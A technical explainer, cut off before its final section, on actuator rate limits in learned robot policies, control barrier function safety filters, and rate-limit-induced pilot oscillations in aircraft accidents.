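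The fraction u/√(1 + u²) lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the action can't move further than R. For example, a joint's action might run from −1 to 1, with δ = 0.2.

| u | u/√(1 + u²) | New action if the last was 0.3 | New action if the last was 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.949 | 0.110 | 0.760 |
| −0.75 | −0.6 | 0.180 | 0.830 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.950 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.490 | 0.997 |

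In the last column, the joint has only 0.05 of room above it, so only upward moves shrink. Because the method calculates R separately for each direction, a designer could set separate limits for rising and falling, as in the "slow up, fast down" pump.

Unlike clipping, this formula always gives a slightly larger action for a larger u, so the critic's gradient can still reach the policy. The slope, R/(1 + u²)^(3/2), shrinks as u moves away from zero. In the 0.3 column, it falls from 0.102 at u = 0.75 to 0.006 at u = 3. Liao and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on u² to keep the network's output in the useful range. Training on Ant became unbalanced between joints when they made this penalty very weak, and the policy used only about a fifth of its permitted change when they made it very strong.

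### Why a ball wastes room

An earlier method, SRad (2023), uses the same squashing formula but applies it to all the joints together, with a single radius. The allowed changes then form a ball, whereas separate limits on each joint form a box. For the ball to fit inside the box, its radius can be no larger than the smallest limit.

If two joints can change by at most 0.5 and 0.2 in either direction, the box of allowed changes is a 1.0 by 0.4 rectangle with an area of 0.4. The ball is a circle of radius 0.2 with an area of about 0.126, so it covers 31% of the box. The ball limits the first joint to 0.2 instead of 0.5, and if either joint moves the full 0.2, the other can't move at all.

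The loss grows quickly with the number of joints. Liao and colleagues give the ratio of the two volumes for d joints as

(2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1) / π^(d/2)) × (δ_1 · δ_2 · … · δ_d) / (δ_min)^d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For HalfCheetah's six joints, the first factor is 12.4 and the second is 15.6, so the box is about 194 times as large as the ball. The first factor comes from the corners that any ball misses, and the second comes from the unequal limits. A designer could remove the second by stretching the ball to match each joint's limit. The version that Liao and colleagues tested didn't do this, so it was an easy baseline to beat, and its return on HalfCheetah was only 1,432.

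### The cost in return

Liao and colleagues ran DD-SRad five times on each task with each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3. Comparing the results under their loose and tight limits gives a rough idea of how much a limit reduces performance.

| Task | SAC, loose → tight | TD3, loose → tight |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,925 → 4,290 (−28%) | 6,650 → 4,329 (−35%) |
| Ant | 4,199 → 3,112 (−26%) | 5,088 → 4,260 (−16%) |
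| Hopper | 2,764 → 2,610 (−6%) | 3,216 → 3,312 (+3%) |

A rate limit seems to reduce performance more when the task needs large, fast changes. HalfCheetah, which has to swing its legs hard to run, lost the most performance. The team also tested a humanoid body, but their "tight" setting gave 12 of its 17 joints a looser limit than the "loose" setting did, so that test can't show how tightening the limit affects performance.

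DD-SRad had the highest average return in all eight tests with tight limits, but some of the margins were small. On HalfCheetah with SAC, a variant with the same limits but a more common squashing function, tanh, reached 4,205, which was 85 below DD-SRad. That gap is much smaller than DD-SRad's standard deviation of 682 between runs. Liao and colleagues also write that their method matches or exceeds the return without any constraint, but their results tables include no unconstrained policy.

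### Do smoother policies do less harm?

These studies mostly measure smoothness, violations of limits, and return. None was designed to test whether a smoother or rate-limited policy does less harm, although a few of their results are relevant to that question.

Liao and colleagues measured how often a robot fell, which is the closest their work comes to measuring harm. They simulated two humanoid robots, the Unitree H1 on rough ground and the smaller G1 on flat ground, with limits taken from the manufacturer's specifications. They trained each method five times and tested every trained policy in 1,000 attempts.

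| Method | H1 return | H1 falls | G1 return | G1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-SRad | 37.1 | 48.7% | 5,473 | 0.3% |
| DD-SRad with tanh | 34.6 | 58.7% | 5,145 | 2.2% |
| Clipping with a penalty | 23.1 | 70.2% | 5,213 | 5.7% |
| Plain clipping | 19.5 | 88.0% | 4,954 | 0.0% |
| Ball | 0.8 | 100% | 1,312 | 91.0% |

Every method in the table kept within the rate limits at every step, yet the H1 fell in 49% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method. A higher return didn't always mean fewer falls, since plain clipping had a lower return on the G1 than clipping with a penalty but was the only method with no falls. The experiment compares ways of imposing a limit, so it can't show whether the robots would have fallen more or less often without one.

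Ahn and colleagues tested their policies on a real Franka robot arm, which had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In simulation, the smoothed and unsmoothed policies all succeeded every time. On the real arm, the unsmoothed policy succeeded on 3 of 36 targets, the one smoothed with CAPS on 18, and the one smoothed with CATS on 26. Smoothing helped the policies transfer from simulation to hardware, but the unsmoothed policy was a weak comparison because it was trained without a reward penalty on action changes, which many robotics teams would have included. The team also used other precautions to run the robot safely, including a controller that makes the arm yield when pushed.

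Kobayashi and Yamanaka used a stronger baseline in their test on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, because every version kept the smoothness penalties in the manufacturer's standard training code. Over ten trials, the robot walked more smoothly and used less energy with their revised L2C2 than with the standard policy, and it followed speed commands about as well. They then doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands. In their video of this harder test, the robot falls with the standard policy but stays up with the smoothed one. This is direct evidence that smoothing can prevent a fall, but they present it as a demonstration and give no count of falls over repeated trials.

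## What do control barrier functions guarantee when actions can change only so fast?

A control barrier function can guarantee that a system stays in its safe set, provided the actuators can carry out the actions the guarantee requires. A rate limit may prevent them from doing so. The guarantee then holds only if the designer accounted for the limit when defining the safe set.

Liao and colleagues' humanoid robots stayed within their rate limits at every step but often fell anyway, because a rate limit doesn't specify which states are dangerous. With a control barrier function, the designer first specifies the dangerous states, and a safety filter then computes which actions avoid them.

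A state can look harmless when it is already too late to prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. A useful safe set therefore includes only states from which the system can keep avoiding harm.

### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

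Write x for the state, u for the action and h(x) for the barrier function, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The simplest choice is a constant α times h. If h is a margin of 5 metres and α is 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. When only 1 metre is left, it may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

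To see why the state stays in the safe set, multiply h by e^(αt). The rate of change of this product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

A margin that starts positive stays positive. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) uses a more general argument for this, the comparison lemma, which doesn't need α(h) to be a constant times h.

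At each step, the filter looks for the allowed action closest to the policy's request:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

For many machines, dh/dt changes linearly with the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve in well under a millisecond. If the policy's request already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

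The condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. It doesn't limit how fast the action may change, because the previous action doesn't appear in this problem. When the system is far from danger, the condition lets the policy jump from one extreme action to the other, and near the boundary of the safe set it may require a jump.

### A car that cannot brake at once

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A natural barrier is the distance left over after stopping,

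h = d − v²/16,

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. If b is the current braking, then dh/dt = −v + vb/8, and the filter's condition becomes

b ≥ 8(1 − αh/v).

At 30 metres the margin is 5 metres. With α = 1, the filter requires braking of at least 6 m/s² immediately, even if the car wasn't braking a moment earlier. If the brakes can do that, the car stops in time.

Now suppose braking can build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, a rate limit of 5 m/s³. The brakes take 1.6 seconds to reach full force. In that time the car covers 28.6 metres and slows only to 13.6 metres per second. It needs another 11.6 metres to stop, for a total of about 40 metres. A car that starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle has 1.4 metres left when its brakes reach full force, and hits the obstacle at about 12.7 metres per second (46 kilometres an hour). The barrier formula gives a 5-metre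 margin at the 30-metre mark because it assumes instant braking.

A smaller α makes the filter brake earlier and more gradually. For a car approaching at a steady 20 metres per second, the filter first requires braking when h = v/α, and it requires the braking to increase at a rate of at most 8α.

| α (per second) | Distance at which braking starts | Fastest build-up required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 m | 4 m/s³ |
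| 1 | 45 m | 8 m/s³ |
| 4 | 30 m | 32 m/s³ |

Only α = 0.5 keeps the required braking within what these brakes can do, and only if the obstacle is visible from 65 metres away. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead, the filter immediately requires braking at 3 m/s². The brakes can't respond that quickly, even though the car still has 10 metres more than it needs to stop.

Flight-control engineers face the same choice. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (Autenrieb, 2025) simulated a missile whose fins could turn by at most 90 degrees per second. The filter had to keep the angle of attack below 15 degrees while the controller was trying to reach 20. Two settings, which play the role of α, determined how closely the missile could approach the 15-degree limit before the filter stepped in. Both pairs of settings tested kept the angle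 below 15 degrees. With settings of 3 and 5, the fins reached their rate limit at the critical moment and had no speed to spare. With 2 and 1 they stayed below it, and Autenrieb used those for the rest of the tests.

### Putting the braking level into the state

Tuning α avoids the problem only in some situations. A more reliable repair is to include the current braking in the state and redefine the margin:

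h = d − S(v, b),

where S(v, b) is the distance the car needs if its braking builds up from b as fast as the limit allows. With t = (8 − b)/5 for the time until full braking,

S = vt − bt²/2 − 5t³/6 + (v − bt − 5t²/2)²/16,

as long as the car is still moving when the brakes reach full force. The first three terms give the distance covered during the build-up, and the last gives the distance at full braking.

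| Current braking | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Margin at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 m | −10.1 m |
| 4 m/s² | 28.7 m | 1.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 5.0 m |

The same distance and speed can be safe or unsafe depending on how hard the car is already braking. A dosing policy's state should include the last dose for much the same reason.

The filter now chooses how fast the braking changes, so the old rate limit becomes an ordinary magnitude limit on this new action. An allowed choice always exists, because if the braking builds up at the full 5 m/s³, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant and the condition holds. However, the safe set is smaller. At 20 metres per second with the brakes off, the car now has to stay at least 40 metres away instead of 25.

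It is not always this easy to find a formula for the distance needed. A common alternative is a high-order control barrier function, which starts from a simpler margin and applies the barrier condition more than once. If h is just the distance d, then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't contain the braking at all. The designer therefore defines a second function, ψ = dh/dt + k₁h, and requires dψ/dt ≥ −k₂ψ. For a car with instant brakes this gives

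b ≥ (k₁ + k₂)v − k₁k₂d.

If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and so does h. But this construction doesn't ensure that the required braking is available. With a rate limit on the braking, the designer would have to apply the condition a third time and check that the result stays within the limit.

### Does an allowed action exist?

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for whether any allowed action meets the safety condition at a given moment. Suppose a system has n actuators with settings u₁ to u_n, and write the condition as

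g₁u₁ + … + g_nu_n ≥ c,

where g_i is the effect of actuator i on dh/dt and c is the total effect required. The most that the actuators can achieve together is

M = Σ max(g_i u_i,min, g_i u_i,max),

which sets each actuator to whichever of its limits helps more. An allowed action exists exactly when c ≤ M.

To include rate limits, they apply the same test to the change in each actuator's setting since the last step. As with the insulin pump that has both kinds of limit, the change can be at most the rate limit times the length of a step, or less if the actuator would otherwise pass the end of its range. The required total falls by the amount the previous settings already contribute.

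The car's braking can change by at most 0.5 m/s² per 0.1-second step. At 30 metres with the brakes off and α = 1, the original barrier requires braking of 6 m/s², so the test fails. With α = 4 it requires no braking, so the test passes, although the car can no longer stop in time. If the car coasts for one more step, it is 28 metres away, the filter requires 3.2 m/s², and the test fails. Autenrieb and colleagues warn that having an allowed action now doesn't guarantee having one later.

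The test is still useful because general-purpose software for quadratic programs can fail to find a solution that exists, and an engineer can use the test to tell whether the software failed or no allowed action exists. In 1,920 random problems that had a solution, one standard solver failed seven times, always close to the limit of what the actuators could do. The team's method solved all 1,920 and correctly rejected another 640 problems that had no solution.

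They also simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces, each of which could move by at most 0.02 radians per step of 0.01 seconds. The controller's target was an angle of attack of about 22 degrees, well above the limit of about 14. Without the filter, the angle reached nearly 24 degrees. With the filter, the angle stayed within its limit at every recorded step, even though the surfaces sometimes reached their rate limits. An allowed action existed at all 2,200 steps. This is encouraging, but the simulation covered only one manoeuvre on a simplified model, and the method did not guarantee the result in advance.

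*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder question of whether an allowed action will always exist, for linear systems with linear safety limits. Under certain conditions on how the safety limits relate to the actuators, its method can calculate before deployment every state in which an allowed action exists. If these states include the whole set in which the filter is supposed to keep the system, the filter will always have an allowed action. The method can also find the smallest α for the last stage of a high-order barrier that achieves this, or show that none does. The paper limits the size of the action, but an engineer could include a rate limit by making the action part of the state, as in the car.

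### Filters that produce smooth actions

Making the action part of the state also prevents jumps in the action. Control theorists call one version of this an integral control barrier function, because the filter sets the action's rate of change and the action is the integral, or running total, of those changes.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, take a similar approach. Their filter sends its output to a small system of equations that produces the action. Limits on the action then become barriers like any others, and they combine all the barriers into one with a soft minimum:

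−(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρh₁) + … + e^(−ρh_N)).

The combined barrier is always slightly below the smallest of the N barriers, so keeping it positive keeps them all positive. In a simulated robot with nine barriers and ρ = 10, it is at most 0.22 below the smallest. The guarantee requires that the system starts inside the combined safe set and that the filter's output can affect the combined barrier everywhere on that set's boundary. The filter's output has no limit, so although the action can't jump, it may still change faster than a real actuator can follow. A designer who needs a fixed rate limit would have to make the rate part of the state too.

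Liu and colleagues' filtered control barrier functions do limit the rate. They pass the filter's output ν through a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes:

du/dt = (ν − u)/τ.

A larger τ gives more smoothing. The safety condition takes this delay into account, so smoothing doesn't undermine the guarantee as it could if someone simply smoothed the filter's output afterwards. Additional barriers keep the action between its limits and also restrict its rate of change:

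−κ(u − u_min) ≤ du/dt ≤ κ(u_max − u),

where κ is a constant that the designer chooses.

This is stricter than an ordinary rate limit. With κ = 0.625 per second, the car's braking can build up at 5 m/s³ from zero, but the permitted rate falls as the braking approaches 8 m/s². The car would brake more smoothly, but would need about 48 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 metres per second.

The guarantee also depends on an assumption that Liu and colleagues state but don't prove in general: at every moment, some value of ν must satisfy all the conditions at once. They suggest tuning the constants to make this true. In their simulation, a small vehicle steered around a circular obstacle, and their filter found an allowed action at every step. They compared it with a standard filter with an added penalty on squared changes in the action. When the vehicle started at an angle of 15 degrees, the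 penalised version reached a point where no allowed action existed, though it succeeded from 30 degrees. The penalty doesn't itself forbid any action, so it probably caused the failure by making the vehicle turn too late. It also did little to smooth the actions.

### Side effects of an active filter

A filter can meet its guarantee on h and still cause other problems. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a controller's stability margins when the filter intervenes. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the system's response could be than the model predicts before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra phase lag the system could tolerate before becoming unstable.

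In one example, the controller alone had a gain margin of 8.14 decibels, meaning it could tolerate a response about 2.5 times too strong or too weak, and a phase margin of 47.2 degrees. Both margins fell to zero while the filter was active, because the filter overrode the controller's corrections to hold one variable near its limit and left errors in the other variable uncorrected. This matters for rate limits because they add phase lag, which has contributed to accidents.

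However, the margins returned to normal whenever the filter was inactive, and every simulated run still reached its target. Autenrieb and colleagues propose filtering the target that the controller aims for instead of the action it sends, so that the controller keeps making its own corrections. This doesn't automatically preserve the margins either, but they prove that the system stays well damped near a steady operating point if the filtered target doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the state.

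Another danger comes from variables that the barrier doesn't include. In Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, a filter keeps a variable x₁ from falling below zero. A third variable changes at the rate

dx₃/dt = x₃ + 3x₁ + x₂,

where x₂ is the rate of change of x₁. Without the filter, the controller brings all three variables to their targets. With the filter, x₁ stays above zero as promised while x₃ grows without bound. If x₃ starts above zero, no action that meets the filter's condition can bring it back.

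Choi and colleagues found the same problem in a cart balancing a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart kept drifting away. A controller they designed to prevent the drift failed when the constants in the barrier condition were 2 but succeeded when they were 10. Larger constants let the system approach its boundary faster, and in the car example a larger α required faster changes in braking. With slow actuators, the constants that prevent drift may therefore be too large for the rate limit. Choi and colleagues assume unlimited actions, so their conditions don't show when a controller can both prevent drift and stay within the rate limit.

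### Noisy measurements

So far we have assumed that the filter has perfect measurements. In *The Space-Time Transform*, Malik (2026) simulated a vehicle approaching a boundary at 6 metres per second from 9.3 metres away. The action was the vehicle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, and it was limited to 3.2 m/s³, the same kind of limit as on the car's brakes. The measurements had typical errors of 0.1 metres in position and 0.3 metres per second in speed.

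A standard high-order filter multiplies the speed by 6.71 and the position by 3.315 to calculate the required jerk, so measurement noise alone shifts the result by about 2 m/s³, nearly two thirds of the limit. Malik ran each filter 50 times and added up all the changes in its commands over 6.5 seconds.

| Filter | Runs that stayed safe | Total change in commands (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard high-order | 64% | 2,186 |
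| High-order with a 5 cm buffer | 100% | 2,178 |
| Malik's filter, main version | 100% | 21 |
| Malik's filter, alternative version | 92% | 47 |

With 200 commands a second, the standard filter changed its jerk command by an average of 1.7 m/s³ per step, about a quarter of the full range. A small buffer restored safety in these runs, but the command still switched rapidly. This switching would wear out real hardware, and a second rate limit, on how fast the jerk can change, would block it.

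Malik's method smooths the part of the safety condition that depends on the measurements and lets the action enter the condition directly. Smoothing introduces a delay, so his proof shows only that the vehicle stays within a set slightly larger than the original safe set. The vehicle may cross the original boundary by a limited amount, which increases with more smoothing. With the alternative version, which responded more slowly at first, the vehicle crossed the boundary in 8% of runs.

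He also tested smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter, and none of those runs stayed safe. This comparison is weak because, in his version, the action dropped out of the safety condition, so the filter had no influence on the vehicle. A more realistic version could still be dangerous, since the smoothed distance can stay positive briefly after the true distance has reached zero.

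### When the dynamics or the barrier are learned

A learned policy doesn't weaken the guarantee. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the filter has to be safe for any request, so it doesn't matter how the policy produces one. The guarantee does depend on the barrier and on the dynamics model the filter uses to predict dh/dt. Designers may learn either from data.

Suppose a learned model overestimates dh/dt by at most ε. The real system then satisfies only

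dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε,

and h can fall as low as −ε/α. With α = 1 per second and an error of 2 metres per second, the margin could reach −2 metres. The designer can restore the guarantee by adding ε to the requirement, so that the filter insists on dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε. This works only if ε really is an upper bound on the error and the actuators can meet the stricter condition.

*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) shows that protecting against model errors can use up almost all of an actuator's range. Its filter, designed for model errors within known bounds, kept a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot safe in all 16 combinations of extreme errors tested. But it used up to 1.173 of the available 1.18 newton-metres of torque, and at the tightest moment the range of safe torques was only 0.007 newton-metres wide, about 0.6% of the limit. A strict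 rate limit could easily have put that range out of reach. The guarantee also excludes measurement noise and errors in how strongly the motor acts on the robot, both of which could easily occur with a learned model.

A filter with no allowance for errors can fail. Autenrieb also tested the missile with three aerodynamic coefficients 40%, 30% and 10% away from the values in the filter's model. The standard filter failed to keep the angle of attack within its limit, both in this test and in one with unmodelled disturbances. An extended version, which actively pushed the missile back after a violation, let the angle of attack leave the safe range in both tests but then brought it back.

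The errors in this work were chosen deliberately, so their sizes were known. A learned model's errors are harder to bound, particularly near the edge of the safe set, because most training data come from ordinary operation. The filter matters most close to danger, where those data are scarce. Suppose a car learned on dry roads that it can brake at 8 m/s², so at 20 m/s it starts braking 25 metres from an obstacle. If a wet road allows only 6.4 m/s², the car will hit the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, even if its brakes act instantly.

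A learned barrier can fail in further ways. It must be negative in every dangerous state, and every state it marks as safe must have an allowed action that keeps the system safe. A neural network trained in a simulator with instant brakes could learn the original barrier, d − v²/16, perfectly and still overestimate the real car's margin by 15 metres at 20 metres per second with the brakes off. More data from the real car wouldn't fully solve the problem if the network received only distance and speed, because it would have to give the same margin to a car with its brakes off and a car braking fully. At that speed and a distance of 30 metres, the true margins are −10.1 and 5 metres.

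Even with the right inputs, checking the network at sampled states doesn't prove anything about the states between them. An engineer could use a Lipschitz bound, as SafeOpt does, to cover the gaps. But at 100 values per variable, the car's three variables require a million checks, and a robot with 30 variables would require 10^60, which is far too many to run.

Without a proof, testing supports only a statistical claim about the conditions tested. If 1,000 independent runs all stay safe, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. The best result in Malik's experiment, 50 safe runs out of 50, is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

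## Can a rate limit cause the accident it was meant to prevent?

A rate limit can cause the accident it was meant to prevent in two ways. It can delay an agent's corrections so much that they increase the error they were supposed to remove, or it can make a single urgent action come too late. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where delayed corrections have contributed to the loss of several aircraft.

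### How a limit delays the response

*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) explains the delay with a simple model of an actuator, the device that moves a control surface on an aircraft's wing or tail. The actuator moves the surface at a speed proportional to the gap between the commanded angle and the actual one. In the paper's example, the speed is 20 degrees per second for each degree of gap, up to a limit of 40 degrees per second, so the surface moves at its top speed whenever the gap is 2 degrees or more.

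Klyde gives the model a command that swings smoothly back and forth at 5 radians per second, or one cycle every 1.26 seconds. He changes only the size of the swing.

| Swing to each side | Fastest movement the command calls for | What the surface does |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 25° per second | Follows smoothly, about 0.05 seconds late |
| 9° | 45° per second | Touches the limit briefly in each cycle, but follows almost as well |
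| 15° | 75° per second | Moves at top speed nearly all the time, tracing a triangle wave well behind the command |

A short formula gives the extra lag in the last case. Write A for the size of the swing, ω for its frequency and V for the rate limit. A quarter of a cycle lasts π/(2ω) seconds, so a surface that always moves at speed V gets πV/(2ω) degrees from its centre in that time. As a fraction of the commanded swing, this is

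K = πV / (2Aω).

The surface keeps rising until the command, already on its way down, meets it. By then the command has fallen to a fraction K of its peak, which happens arccos K after the peak. The phase lag is therefore

φ = arccos K.

For the 15-degree swing, K is 0.84 and the lag is 33 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, or about 0.12 seconds. The formula somewhat overestimates the added lag, which is about 25 degrees in Klyde's exact simulation.

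The lag also appears suddenly. The formula gives no lag for swings up to 12.6 degrees, but 33 degrees of lag at a swing of 15 degrees and 51 at a swing of 20. A pilot who moves the stick only a fifth further than before may find the aircraft responds quite differently.

### From delay to oscillation

The delay becomes dangerous when someone is correcting what they see. Suppose an aircraft's nose is too high and the pilot pushes the stick forward. The response is late, so the pilot pushes harder. The full response is then too large, so the nose drops past the target and the pilot pulls back too far. Under a rate limit, larger commands lengthen the lag, which encourages even larger commands. Engineers call this repeated overshooting a pilot-induced oscillation, although they usually blame the aircraft's design rather than the pilot.

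A control loop's phase margin is the amount of extra lag it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives a typical margin of 45 degrees for the Gripen, a Swedish fighter. A lag of 33 degrees would use up nearly three quarters of that margin. With Klyde's actuator, a swing of about 18 degrees would cause enough lag to use up all of it. The rate limit also makes the control surface move less than the pilot commanded, which can calm some oscillations, but Klyde considers the lag the dominant effect.

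Klyde tests the theory on the first flight of the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, in June 1959. Just before landing, the plane began to pitch up and down at about 3.3 radians per second. Its tail surfaces could move no faster than 15 degrees per second. Standard methods that ignore this limit classify the X-15 as not prone to oscillation and predict that it would become unstable at 5.3 radians per second. When Klyde includes the limit and uses a simple model of the pilot, he predicts an oscillation at 2.64 radians per second. He gets 3.3 by adding a reaction delay and some anticipation to the pilot model, but he chose those settings knowing the answer, so the simpler prediction is the better test.

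### The F-14, the JAS 39 and the YF-22

The National Academies' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes flight tests of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter. The system cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second, and the testers wanted to know whether a pilot could still refuel in the air. They knew the lower limit might cause oscillations, so they approached the tanker in stages and checked the aircraft's handling at each distance. It handled well to about 5 feet from the basket, the funnel at the end of the tanker's fuel hose.

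The oscillation began as soon as the F-14's probe touched the basket. The pilot cut the power and extended the speedbrakes, but the aircraft was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees before the probe came free. A chase plane 500 feet to the side had to manoeuvre hard to avoid a collision.

The testers missed the danger in their step-by-step programme because they were changing the distance, while the lag depended on the size and speed of the pilot's commands. Instruments on a later flight, which ended in a similar departure, showed that these commands tripled in the seconds before contact. Until the last 2 or 3 feet, the pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage. He then switched his attention to the basket and had to be accurate to within inches instead of feet.

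In an invented example, a command that swings by 2.5 degrees at 4 radians per second requires the tail to move at up to 10 degrees per second, so the slower tail can just keep up. If the swing triples to 7.5 degrees, the formula gives a lag of 58 degrees. With the original limit of 35 degrees per second, the tail could follow both commands without extra lag. Tests at every distance down to 5 feet would not reveal this extra lag if the pilot made only the smaller movements.

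The JAS 39 Gripen's second accident happened at a public display in Stockholm. The pilot rolled sharply to level the wings, which drove the control surfaces to their maximum angle and then to their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, so he reversed the stick and drove the surfaces further into the limit. The Gripen is naturally unstable, and its flight computer uses the same surfaces to stabilise it, so the limit also disabled the automatic stabilisation. The effective delay between the pilot's pitch commands and the aircraft's response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800. The nose pitched up and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt. The National Academies class the final loss of control as a divergence rather than an oscillation, so a repeating swing isn't the only thing to look for.

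In the crash of the YF-22, a prototype fighter, the rate limit made the problem of oversensitive controls worse. In April 1992, when the pilot raised the landing gear while starting to climb away from a low pass over a runway, the control software switched to settings that made the aircraft much more sensitive to the stick. Small stick movements were then enough to bring the tail close to its limit of 60 degrees per second. The aircraft hit the runway after four or five pitch oscillations, which began about 40 feet up. The pilot survived. The software was meant for high altitude, and the test team had broken a rule against using thrust vectoring, which steers the engine exhaust, in low flight.

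### Cause or symptom?

In most recorded cases of severe oscillation, the control surfaces were at their rate limits, but that doesn't prove the limits started the oscillation, because one that begins for another reason can grow until it reaches the limit.

In a 1994 test landing of the Boeing 777, the rate limit was involved only once the aircraft's swings were large. The automatic speedbrakes jolted the aircraft during the landing. It pitched up and down after touchdown, and its elevators, which control pitch, reached their limits of 40 to 45 degrees per second. Boeing's engineers later asked a pilot to hold a precise nose angle on the runway, and a small oscillation appeared. They traced it mainly to part of the control software that gave too much weight to accumulated past errors. They reduced that weight from 8 to 3 at touchdown, and control improved significantly.

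Klyde concludes that rate limiting can trigger an oscillation or result from one, and that severe rate limiting can also occur without one. The National Academies take the possibility that the limit comes first more seriously than earlier investigators did, and cite the F-14 as evidence. In their worked example, though, the pilot has to be controlling the aircraft so tightly that the phase margin is already below 20 degrees. A limit may therefore be the last of several causes, and a well-damped system may reach the same limit safely.

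Raising the limit doesn't always solve the problem. Alcalá, Gordillo and Aracil point out in *Phase compensation design for prevention of PIO due to actuator rate saturation* that early F/A-18 fighters had rolling oscillations even though their ailerons could move at 100 degrees per second. Engineers can't just remove the limit either. Rundqwist and colleagues explain that the Gripen's software limits keep its hydraulic actuators from reaching their physical limits. According to Klyde, reaching a physical limit can damage the hardware and makes the actuator much less responsive.

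### Reversing sooner

Engineers have instead tried to keep the limit and reduce the lag. An ordinary limiter keeps moving the surface towards the command until the two meet, even after the pilot has reversed the stick. Suppose a command rises from 0 to 10 degrees in one second and falls back to 0 in the next, and the surface can move at 4 degrees per second. When the command reverses, the surface has reached only 4 degrees, so it keeps rising for another 0.43 seconds. A phase-compensated limiter is designed to reverse the surface when the command reverses, without letting it move any faster.

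This can leave the surface in the wrong place. If the command fell only from 10 to 8 degrees and then stayed there, an ideal limiter of this kind would move the surface down from 4 to 3.2 degrees, away from the 8 the pilot wanted, and would then have to remove the error gradually. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters recovered much of the lost phase in simulations, with only a small temporary error after rapid reversals. But Kendall (2008), in *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters*, says side effects in normal flight had held back their adoption. He proposes leaving the compensation off until the commands become unusually large.

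Alcalá and colleagues simulated the X-15 with and without a compensator they had designed. The pitch oscillation continued indefinitely without the compensator and died away with it. But their simulated pilot always corrected in the same proportion to the error, whereas a real pilot under stress may start making much larger corrections.

*A Comparison of Nonlinear Algorithms to Prevent Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (Hanley, 2003) tested two designs in a computer model, a ground simulator and a specially equipped test aircraft. One, from Saab, used a filter to advance the pilot's command. The other, from the Air Force Institute of Technology, tracked how the command was changing and reversed the control surface to match. Saab's design did better in all three settings, but neither design could prevent oscillations when the aircraft handled poorly and the rate limit was low, which is when a pilot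 would most need help.

Anti-windup changes how the controller behaves while the actuator is at its limit. Many controllers add up past errors, and the total keeps growing if the actuator can't keep up. The controller then pushes too hard for too long, which engineers call windup. An anti-windup compensator measures the difference between the movement the controller requested and the movement the limit allowed, and uses it to correct the next command.

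In 2007, Brieger, Kerr and colleagues tested six of these compensators on a modified airliner (*Flight testing of low-order anti-windup compensators for improved handling and PIO suppression*). They halved the rate limit on the ailerons to make its effects more pronounced, then asked two pilots to follow a moving target and rate the aircraft. One pilot gave better overall ratings with all six compensators, and the other with four. The first pilot's typical tracking error fell from 10 degrees to between 5 and 7 with five of the compensators. The second pilot's error was smaller with two and larger with four.

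The ratings probably overstate the benefit a little, because the pilots always flew the uncompensated aircraft first and knew they were doing so. One compensator that had worked well in an earlier series of flights hardly helped in this one. Brieger and colleagues suggest that the pilots flew more aggressively in the earlier series, which would have made the rate limit matter more.

### Too slow for an emergency

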